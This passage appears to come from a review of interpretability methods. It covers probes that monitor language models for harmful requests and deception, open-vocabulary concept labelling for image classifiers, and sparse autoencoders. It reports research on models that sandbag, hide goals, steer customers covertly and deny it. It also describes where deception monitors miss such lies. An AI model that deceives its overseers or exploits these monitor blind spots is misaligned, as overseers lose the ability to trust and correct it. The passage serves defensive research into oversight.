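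The overall error rate hides some of these failures. Kramár and colleagues combine their tests into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighted error was 2.6% for the selected probe and 3.5% for the attention probe, although the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks. The weighting makes sense for a company that rarely sees an attack and does not want to block its customers, but the two averages alone don't show how differently the probes handle long inputs.

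### How many of the alarms are right?

False alarms matter so much because the thing a monitor looks for is usually rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Both figures sound good. Now suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless ones:

- correct alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
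- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore wrong. If one request in 100 were harmful, about 49% of the same probe's alarms would be right. At the original rate of harmful requests, half its alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that are impractical in real use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

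A company can combine a probe with a language model, which is slower and more expensive but usually more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. This combination, called a cascade, dismisses requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model processed only about 8% of the cases, and the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. They caution that the error bars are wide.

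The base-rate example shows why such a combination is attractive. Suppose a second check examines all 10,094 alarms, keeps 95% of the correct ones and rejects 99% of the false ones. About 90 correct and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% are correct, and the second check, which takes more compute, runs on only 1% of the traffic. This assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the harmless security questions that resembled attacks, so the language model may often misclassify the same requests as the probe.

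A cascade also can't catch a harmful request that the first-stage probe confidently classifies as harmless. If Google had used its simplest probe as the first stage, a harmful request buried in a million tokens of code could have received a low score and never reached the second stage.

### Is deception one category?

Deception is harder to define than a harmful request, which can be checked against a policy. It might include a direct lie, a true statement chosen to mislead, silence about an important fact, or deliberately poor performance on a test (which researchers call sandbagging).

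In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether one probe could cover such different behaviours. They paired each simple factual statement in their training data once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, then trained the probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They then tested the probe on answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on ten varied datasets.

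A probe trained with a generic instruction pair had a mean AUC of 0.689 across the datasets. The researchers then wrote more specific instructions, including pairs for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the mean to 0.721. When they chose the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797.

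The second gain is an upper limit, because the highest of many noisy scores partly reflects luck. To check how much luck mattered, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They also generated a new test set for each of the 16 types. The probe meant for the type ranked in the top three of the 16 on 8 of these test sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe on 12. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but it does not reliably identify the best probe.

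The largest single gain from using a specific probe instead of the generic one deserves some scepticism. On questions where a model knows the facts but is under pressure to lie, the generic probe scored 0.374 and the best specific one 0.697. Because 0.374 is worse than chance, reversing the generic probe would have given 0.626 without any new training. In one of its errors, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may react to an answer that departs from the assigned role.

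Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore probably contain the relevant information, although near-perfect scores within one dataset can also come from shortcuts, as they did for harmful requests. Among the 16 specific probes, those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave strongly correlated scores, while the counterfeiting probe's scores did not correlate strongly with the others. On this evidence, deception looks like several overlapping categories that do not closely match the 16 names.

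A detector can score well on a mix of lies while missing most lies of one kind. *DolusChat*, a dataset of truthful and dishonest answers, includes lies that models told because of an instruction and lies they told without one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for two Llama models had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on the combined data, but at the threshold in use they flagged only 9% and 2% of the uninstructed lies. The paper describes these lies as subtle and therefore doesn't treat the low rates as strong evidence that the detectors are broken. But someone monitoring a model that nobody has told to lie needs to catch the uninstructed lies.

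### Does the model believe what it says?

A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If a model is trained to say that the sky is green, it lies only if it still believes that the sky is not green. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that many earlier tests never established that the model held such a contrary belief, so a probe that failed them may have had no lie to detect.

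In one study, researchers trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. They kept only examples where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed something its answer denied. They fitted two kinds of probe to examples in which the model had been instructed to lie. On other instructed lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 for one kind of probe and 0.81 for the other. On lies from the models with hidden behaviours, it fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

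The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed the model to show one of the hidden behaviours instead of training it to, the first probe still did poorly, so it apparently could not detect that style of lie. The second scored 0.85, which suggests that training the lie into the model had caused that probe's decline. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined an influential deception probe from 2025 and found an error in how its published code set the threshold. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

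Role-play further complicates the idea of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on three language models that answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones quite well. But all the false answers and none of the true ones followed a character instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

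The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows AUCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe's training examples contrast | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Correct answer breaks the rule |
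|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

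The first four rows are probes from earlier work, and all of them fell below chance on the last test. They seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, because obedience and truth usually went together in their training data. This fits the Boeing example, in which the truthful answer also went against the model's instructions. The fourth probe had almost 130,000 training responses and the lowest score of the five, so a large dataset doesn't prevent this problem by itself.

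The last row shows the researchers' own probe. To break the link between truth and obedience in its training data, they added questions that the model had been ordered to answer wrongly, and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. They note that the perfect score is therefore unsurprising, but the probe also did best with the character instructions, which were not in its training data. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for misleading associations almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction. Some other misleading association, not yet identified, must have been involved.

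Researchers also disagree about what to label as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, and because a user sees the same false content either way. Natarajan and colleagues count it as a fault when a probe flags harmless fiction. Flagging the same sentence from a flat-earth character could therefore be a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in the other. More labelled data will not settle this disagreement, because somebody first has to decide what the probe is for.

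### Looking for directions that transfer

If the activations contain the right information but the probe relies on something else in them, restricting what the probe can use might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other datasets. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports in which a model conceals insider trading and 0.606 on answers in which a model sandbags.

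They then reduced the training activations to their 100 main directions of variation (principal components). Probes trained on the test datasets in this reduced space scored at least 0.869, so it still contained the necessary information. The researchers used labelled test examples to select components one at a time and found that sets of about 8 to 15 worked well, even though the probe's weights still came only from role-play. This raised AUC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

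A company facing an unknown kind of deception would have no such labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the difference, and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the probe whose components were selected using test labels. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The method helped least on the dataset where the original probe had done worst. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset.

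In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor or a cover-up operator, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower or a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions in which these averages differed. They then gave probes only each activation's coordinates along these three directions, instead of the thousands of numbers it contains.

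Such probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, and the largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. They lost some accuracy when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, presumably because three numbers leave out useful details. The researchers repeated the experiment for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Like "deception", the word "sycophancy" may therefore cover behaviours that the model represents differently. The evidence comes from two small Llama models, and both methods still depend on someone choosing suitable characters or training scenarios.

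### When a probe is the right tool

Despite these failures, developers have strong practical reasons to use probes. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes perform about as well as a language-model monitor at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google drew on their results for the probes it now uses in Gemini.

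A probe can do even better when the category is well defined and the developer has many examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's language model Beam, trained on over a million labelled passages from long agent conversations in which the model writes code and uses tools. The labels distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply to it, so the probe can respond to each separately. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. With one additional graphics processor, running the probe slowed the system's output by only 0.6%.

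This result is convincing for the kinds of misuse in the data. The developers built their examples to cover known attack techniques from two public catalogues, so the test is weaker evidence about techniques that neither catalogue lists. Language models produced all the training labels, and a passage received a label only if every line of reasoning the labelling system explored led to the same answer. The 93.1% therefore excludes the ambiguous passages, which a monitor in use would still have to score.

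The best evidence for deception probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception in general. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In the training examples, the falsehood is usually clear from the conversation itself, for instance because the model contradicts a result it has just seen. The probes were also larger than a linear probe and could combine activations from several layers and tokens.

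Probes trained on labelled text worked well on material quite different from their training data. In a test where AI agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest monitor that saw only the agents' actions. The probes also detected false answers that Chinese models gave on politically sensitive topics, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

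Two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, which was true for one model and false for the other. A probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.995, a result that is especially hard to explain by wording alone. Seven of the study's eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues, whose simpler probes had struggled with them. Performance on the secret-task test was still improving when the training data ran out. Narrow probes and small datasets may therefore explain a good part of the earlier failures.

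### What a list of known types leaves uncovered

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears most and use probes made for them. This is reasonable advice, but it relies on another fixed list, which can leave out some types of deception.

Running many specific probes at once covers more types but produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and made independent errors, 1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15% of harmless inputs would trigger at least one probe. Correlated probes would flag fewer harmless inputs but add less coverage. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each independent probe would need a rate of about 0.06%. That would require higher thresholds, and the results from *AgentDecept* show how quickly detection can fall as the threshold rises.

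Even the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues cover only part of what people mean by deception, since their definition excludes statements that are true but misleading. The probes' results also depend on the context. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users.

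The person using the probe may also need to know what to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each action an agent takes and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In long programming tasks, general questions caused too many false alarms, so they asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" They knew to ask this because they had given the agents a hidden side task.

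## Does an open vocabulary remove the limit?

Hollinsworth and colleagues could ask an agent about a hidden side task in ordinary words, so they didn't need labelled examples of such tasks. Researchers who explain image models have tried something similar with concept lists. A method has an open vocabulary if it can score any concept that a person or a model can put into words, without labelled examples of that concept. With such a method, the engineer could type "wheelchair", or have another model propose the word from an image of the street, instead of having annotators mark wheelchairs in thousands of photographs.

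### Scoring a concept from its name

Most of these methods build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or on one of its relatives. CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on a very large collection of images with accompanying text, so that an image and its own text get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To score a concept, a researcher puts its name into a phrase such as "a photo of a wheelchair" and computes the cosine similarity

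s(x, a) = E_I(x) · E_T(a) / (|E_I(x)| |E_T(a)|)

where x is the image, a is the phrase, and E_I and E_T are the two encoders. Suppose a photograph has the vector (3, 4), "wheelchair" has (4, 3) and "bicycle" has (4, −3). The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for "wheelchair" and 0 for "bicycle".

CLIP still relies on human descriptions. It can link the word "wheelchair" to the picture only if its training data contained enough pictures of wheelchairs with text that mentioned them. But nobody had to label those pictures for the engineer's purpose, and the same two encoders can score thousands of other words.

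Real similarities are much lower than in the example. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one version of CLIP to compare about 31,000 images of unusual things with the names of those things, and found an average similarity of only 0.30. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold before using such a score to decide whether a wheelchair is present.

### Longer lists, written by a language model

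Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses these scores to label neurons. It needs only unlabelled images and a list of phrases, whereas Network Dissection needed outlines of every object. For each neuron, it picks the phrase whose scores across the images best follow the strength of the neuron's responses. For example, a neuron that responds most to the photographs that best match "wheelchair" gets that label. The phrases are still predefined, as Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. La Rosa and Gilpin add that methods of this kind measure correlation and do not check where in the image the concept is.

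Label-free concept bottleneck models, also from 2023, use CLIP's scores in place of human concept labels. A language model proposes the concepts from the names of the output classes, so "cardinal" might yield "red feathers" and "a crest". Long lists are easy to produce this way, but the language model has no access to the images. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) compared the lists from several later designs and found entries about where a bird breeds or what it eats, which nobody can check in a photograph.

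Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 successor, MM-CBM, which can also handle classes that nobody specified during training. It converts both the image and a piece of text into scores on the same list of concepts, then measures how well the two sets of scores match:

z = exp(τ) × (sum of the n largest products I_c T_c) / (|I| |T|)

Here I_c is the image's score for concept c, T_c is the text's score for the same concept, and τ is a learned constant. The model first sets negative scores to zero. Suppose the list contains "wheel", "seat" and "road" but not "wheelchair". A photograph might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on these concepts, and the text "wheelchair" might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The products are 0.72, 0.42 and 0, so the model can match the photograph to the word and attribute the match to a wheel and a seat, although an office chair on castors could get the same explanation.

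Users can type any query, but the explanation still comes from a fixed list of concepts. When Shi and colleagues searched for an image of "something broken", the explanation for the model's choice was mainly "landfill" and "car crash".

Shi and colleagues also measured how much a fixed list reduces accuracy. With a general list of 15,000 concepts and no training on the test datasets, MM-CBM came close to CLIP on ten classes of everyday things (95.3% against 96.2%). On 200 bird species, it reached only 36.3%, against CLIP's 62.3%. CLIP's vectors evidently contain information about birds that the scores on 15,000 concepts do not preserve. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list may lack the attributes that distinguish the species. When they had a language model write a list for the birds and trained on bird photographs, accuracy rose to 75.0%. Because they changed both the list and the training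 data, the gain can't be attributed to the list alone.

Their test of whether each score measures the concept it is named after is harder to interpret. They raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had marked as present in each test image, and accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. With shuffled concept labels, it fell to 53.5%. These results suggest that the names matter, but the marks may also have revealed the correct class. This would have happened if Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way as the training images, where the detector searched only for concepts proposed for each image's correct class.

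### A list the user can rewrite

La Rosa and Gilpin still search for the logical combination of concepts that best overlaps with a neuron's activations, but they replace the human outlines with outlines from a model. Their method works as follows:

1. The user writes a list of concepts, divided into subsets such as objects, parts and colours.
2. A segmentation model assigns every pixel of every image to the concept in each subset that fits it best. The main experiments use one named CAT-Seg.
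3. The program runs the usual search on these outlines, once for each of the neuron's five activation ranges.
4. The user looks at the result, adds or removes concepts, and runs the affected subsets again.

To check whether explanations get worse without human outlines, the researchers explained 512 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with human outlines and once with their replacements, using the same images and concept names. In the lowest range, the average overlap (intersection over union) was 0.219 with human outlines and 0.212 with the replacements. In the highest range, it was 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the replacements.

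These scores are close, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The lowest range often has no meaningful explanation, and the search returns a default label. The two methods' default labels differ only in whether they include "building" or "person". In the highest range, where explanations are more informative, the methods shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but others were errors, such as the segmentation model labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. For 19% of the concepts, the competing labels appeared together in at most half of the relevant images.

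The scores are also not directly comparable, because each method measures overlap with its own outlines. For example, the neuron that responds to wheelchairs is active on 100 pixels. With human outlines, "chair" shared 20 of those pixels and scored 0.11. Suppose that "wheelchair" is not on the list, so the segmentation model labels wheelchairs as chairs. If its "chair" outlines cover 200 pixels, 90 of which overlap with the neuron's, the score is 90/(100 + 200 − 90) ≈ 0.43. The segmentation error has raised the score almost fourfold, although the label is still incomplete.

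The method's advantage is clearer where human outlines do not exist. La Rosa and Gilpin explained 2,048 neurons of a bird classifier using bird photographs and a list of species, colours, shapes and parts. Running the classifier on a general dataset that did have human outlines instead produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". Participants in a 100-person study rated the concepts' relevance to the task at an average of 4.30 out of 5 with the open vocabulary and 1.51 with the general dataset. The list came largely from the categories in the bird dataset's annotations, so people had already worked out which properties mattered.

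An editable list helps when a person notices that a concept is missing. One neuron in the scene classifier was labelled "trade name", with an overlap of 0.093, but its images suggested shops and shop windows. After the researchers added these concepts, the search included them and the overlap rose. Users cannot impose an explanation they prefer, because the search keeps a new concept only if it improves the overlap. The engineer could add "wheelchair" the same way in minutes, once she had seen the images and suspected that the label was wrong.

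La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that their list can't contain every concept. The segmentation model computes a score for each concept at each pixel and has to hold all the scores in memory at once. They would like to test the 10,000 most common English words. At 512 by 512 pixels and four bytes per score, the scores for a single image would take up about 10.5 gigabytes.

Keeping the list short is also risky, because the segmentation model has to assign a listed concept to every pixel. Anything without a suitable name gets a wrong one, which also spoils the outlines of the concept whose name it gets. Adding "other" or "background" helps only if the segmentation model learned to use such a category. The tool therefore still relies on the closed-world assumption it was meant to remove. Adding a concept can also change how the model labels unrelated pixels, although the researchers saw only minor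 effects on the explanations. Abstract properties such as patterns are especially difficult, because these models learned from phrases designed for objects.

### New concepts for every image

With either kind of list, someone has to think of "wheelchair" before the analysis begins. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, leave this to a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. Their method needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For each image, Gemma 3 proposes concepts in its own words, and a segmentation model, SAM3, locates each one. The program discards any concept that SAM3 can't locate. A third model then erases one concept at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings, and the classifier scores the edited image. The contribution of concept k_i is

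s_i = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃_i)

where x is the original image, x̃_i is the image without the concept, ŷ is the class that the classifier originally predicted, and f_ŷ is its confidence in that class. Suppose the vehicle's confidence in "stop" is 0.95 for the man in the wheelchair and 0.30 after the wheelchair has gone. The contribution is 0.65.

This could help the engineer find out whether a distinct pattern for wheelchairs triggers the stop. If it does, erasing the wheelchair should have a much larger effect. She also didn't have to put "wheelchair" on a list.

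Russo and colleagues compared their method, OCCAM, with CE-FAM, which needs access to the classifier's activations and uses a fixed vocabulary. On the Broden images, OCCAM produced at least one usable concept for 99.6% of images and CE-FAM for 82.0%. Where both worked, erasing an OCCAM concept lowered a standard classifier's confidence by 47.2% on average, compared with 44.2% for CE-FAM. Erasing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 93.9% for OCCAM and 84.1% for CE-FAM. The researchers also used a different dataset to test how well the regions each method located matched human outlines. OCCAM did better than CE-FAM on all three measures for one classifier, worse on all three for another, and better on only one for the third.

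A large drop does not necessarily make a good explanation. One of the concepts proposed for a photograph of a macaw is "macaw", and we would expect any classifier to stop recognising the bird once it is erased. In the researchers' summary for this class, "parrot" and "tropical bird" also have large effects, while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. They read this as a sign that the classifier doesn't rely much on the beak or eye, but a beak covers far fewer pixels than a parrot, and these figures do not adjust for size. The comparison with CE-FAM doesn't adjust for size either, and it excludes only regions that cover at least 99% of the image.

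The drop also comes from erasing a whole region, and the concept's name is only one description of what was in it. If SAM3 marks the same pixels for "wheelchair", "chair" and "metal frame", all three get the same contribution. "Youth" was among one classifier's most influential concepts for images of volleyball. Erasing a young player also removes her clothes, her pose and perhaps the ball in her hands, so the result is poor evidence that the classifier responds to age.

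Removing concepts one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a self-driving vehicle stops whenever it detects a pedestrian crossing or a wheelchair, and the image contains both. The vehicle would still stop if only one were erased, so both would get a contribution near zero.

Erasing an object can change the image in ways largely unrelated to the concept. Without his wheelchair, the man appears to sit in mid-air, and the classifier may react to this or to a smear left by the editing. Russo and colleagues checked for such effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of image features in two collections and is 0 when they match. The distance was 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for the second dataset, and they conclude that removing the concepts caused the drops in confidence.

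That conclusion is too strong. Two large collections can have similar statistics even if many individual edits look wrong, and the method measures contributions image by image. Erasing an irrelevant region of the same size, such as a patch of wall, would be a more direct check. If this lowered the confidence in "stop" by 0.20, only about 0.45 of the original 0.65 could be attributed to the wheelchair.

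Free naming also makes it harder to combine results across images. Gemma may write "parrot" for one photograph and "avian" for the next, so the evidence for one idea is split across several names. The researchers store all results in a graph that a language model can query for averages. In a test on only five classes, people rated the resulting summaries slightly higher than summaries from plain text (4.70 against 4.55 out of 5).

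### Decisions that pass through a caption

OCCAM can only test the concepts that Gemma mentions, but the classifier may rely on others. Cagliyan and colleagues avoid this problem by building a new classifier whose only input is a written description. A multimodal model, usually a small version of Qwen3-VL, writes five captions for each image. A program replaces class names and broader group names with a general term such as "the object", so that the caption can't state the answer. A text classifier then scores each caption, and the system averages the five sets of scores.

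To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how far the score for the correct class falls:

Δ = max(0, z(caption) − z(caption without the phrase))

They group similar phrases and rank the groups by their total effect. The concepts are phrases from the captions, so nobody writes a concept list.

The system identified 76.9% of the birds correctly. Several bottleneck models that use image vectors did worse, and the best in the comparison reached 86.7%, but the models differ in too many ways to rank fairly. On 102 kinds of flower, the system was 84.2% accurate using captions, well below the 94% to 99% of the models that used images. Small differences in petals may be hard to describe in a caption, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

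Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction. It has an advantage over a bottleneck whose two parts train together, because the captioning model isn't rewarded for hiding useful information in its output. Anyone can also read everything that the classifier receives. But a caption can still carry information beyond what it describes. Like a bottleneck trained on the bird data, Qwen could recognise a crow and list its usual attributes. Removing the word "crow" afterwards would leave those attributes in the caption. The text classifier may also learn to rely on wording that happens to correlate with a class.

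In a test of human corrections, the researchers added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified bird species rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the classifier responds to the phrases, but the researchers chose them using the correct class rather than the image. A person who corrected captions without knowing the species might improve accuracy less.

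For the engineer, the main drawback is that this method does not explain the network she already has. She would have to replace it with one that reads captions. If a caption left out the wheelchair, she could notice by comparing it with the photograph, but the vehicle would have only the caption.

### What can the naming model recognise?

Each of these methods replaces the annotators with a model that has to recognise the concept. To measure how well such models do with unusual things, Luo and colleagues built OODConceptBench, published in October 2026 (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the familiar data). It has 560 concepts in seven categories, including recent developments, fictional things, culturally specific objects, textures and unusual viewpoints. The researchers collected images by web search and image generation, then removed those that resembled common categories. This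 left 30,752 images in the full set and 14,285 in a harder subset.

They tested 37 models. The best recognised 79.8% of the concepts in the full set and 59.6% in the harder one, while the weakest recognised about 1% in both. On the harder set, fictional things were the easiest category, with an average of 68.9%, and textures and other fine details were the most difficult, with an average of 24.6%. The low score for textures fits La Rosa and Gilpin's complaint about patterns.

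A concept counts as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeds a threshold, so the meaning of these percentages depends on how that threshold was set. For each model, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary images, such as handwritten digits and pets, and recorded each image's highest similarity to any of 553 concept names. They set the threshold so that about 5% of these images exceeded it.

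This standard is demanding because an ordinary image has 553 chances to produce a high score, while the test image has to pass with one particular name. A model could rank the right name first and still fail, or pass while giving a wrong name a higher score. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly measure how often CLIP-Dissect or a similar method would choose the wrong label.

The harder set needs even more caution, because Luo and colleagues used one version of CLIP to select it. They included an image if that model gave it a similarity below 0.3031 with the image's own concept. The same model's threshold for recognition was 0.2949, so it could only recognise images in the narrow range between the two numbers. The model's 15.0% score on the harder set is therefore almost entirely a result of how the images were selected.

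The selection also exaggerates progress over time. On the harder set, models from 2021 averaged 22.8% recognition and models from 2025 averaged 52.4%. But three of the five 2021 models share the design of the model that selected the images, and they scored 11% to 15%. The other two scored about 36% and 37%.

The other models' results are more informative. All of them, including those with different designs and training data, also did worse on the harder set. Replacing one naming model with another of the same general kind may therefore not help much with a difficult concept. However, mislabelled images could explain some of the shared difficulty. The researchers' manual check removed unusable files but did not confirm that each image showed its assigned concept. An image that did not show its concept would tend to have a low similarity to it and so end up in the harder set, where every good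 model would rightly reject it.

All 37 models are CLIP-style encoders that compare an image with a given text. The results apply most directly to CLIP-Dissect, label-free bottlenecks and segmentation models built on CLIP. They provide little evidence about models that write their own descriptions, such as Gemma in OCCAM or Qwen in the caption system.

*Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tested four generative models of this kind, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw a marked region of an image and had to name it in one word, usually from a list of allowed answers. The models named whole objects correctly in 62% to 88% of cases. In a pilot with 500 images, the largest model named only 44.2% of object parts correctly. Enlarging the regions raised this to 51.0%, so part of the difficulty came from how the images were presented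 to the model.

For one dataset, the list of about 3,000 names was too long for the prompt, so the models answered freely and a text encoder matched each answer to the closest name on the list. Scoring these answers therefore still required a fixed list.

None of these experiments used a leading model from late 2026 to name concepts. A stronger model would probably recognise more, but it would still list only some of what it recognises. A street scene contains hundreds of nameable things, and a model that can identify a wheelchair when asked may omit it from a list of ten.

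### Where the limit is now

An open vocabulary mostly replaces one limit with another. Labels no longer have to come from the objects that annotators outlined years ago, but they still depend on what the naming model can recognise, what it includes in its descriptions and whether a short phrase exists for the property that the network uses. This is a large improvement for ordinary objects, because an engineer can add a missing word in a few minutes instead of building a new dataset. An open vocabulary helps least with fine textures, small parts and culturally specific things, where the naming models are weakest.

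The explanation can look just as complete when the naming model fails. A segmentation model that doesn't recognise wheelchairs will mark a chair, and Gemma may output "man", "chair" and "wheels". The engineer's own list produced nearly the same words, but she may trust these more because nobody restricted the vocabulary.

She can test for this by collecting fifty photographs of wheelchairs, including empty ones and people seen from behind, and counting in how many the naming model identifies the wheelchair. If it identifies 48, she can probably rely on the word "wheelchair" in similar scenes. If it identifies 20, the absence of the word from an explanation means very little. The test still needs labelled photographs, though far fewer than a concept dataset, and she can run it only for objects she has thought of.

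## Can a method discover the relevant concepts without labels?

An open vocabulary helps only if a person or a model comes up with the word "wheelchair". The engineer could instead search the activations her network computes on the road for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used to examine a truthfulness probe. A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations, so nobody has to label wheelchairs, or even think of them, before training.

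### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer usually represents many more properties than it has entries. Each entry therefore helps to represent many properties at once, which is one reason why single neurons often have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the properties again. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

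W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in the list is the value of one feature, and a feature is active when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Every feature has its own direction in activation space, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results, plus a constant b_dec. Together, the directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

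|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The reconstruction term, |x − x̂|², grows with the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term adds up the feature values, so every active feature increases the loss, and λ sets how strongly. All directions have length one, since otherwise training could shrink the sparsity term by making the values tiny and the directions long.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the dictionary contains only a "person" direction (1, 0) and a "bicycle" direction (0, 1). A wheelchair produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The decoder can rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of "person" and 1.6 of "bicycle", with a penalty of 2.8λ. With a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), it can do so from a single value of 2, with a penalty of 2λ. Training can therefore lower the loss without any labels by giving wheelchairs their own feature, even though the dictionary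 then has more directions than the activation has entries.

Many newer autoencoders replace the sparsity term with a Top-K rule, which keeps only the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. With either design, people still choose the layer, the dictionary size, the degree of sparsity and the inputs that supply the activations.

### Where human categories return

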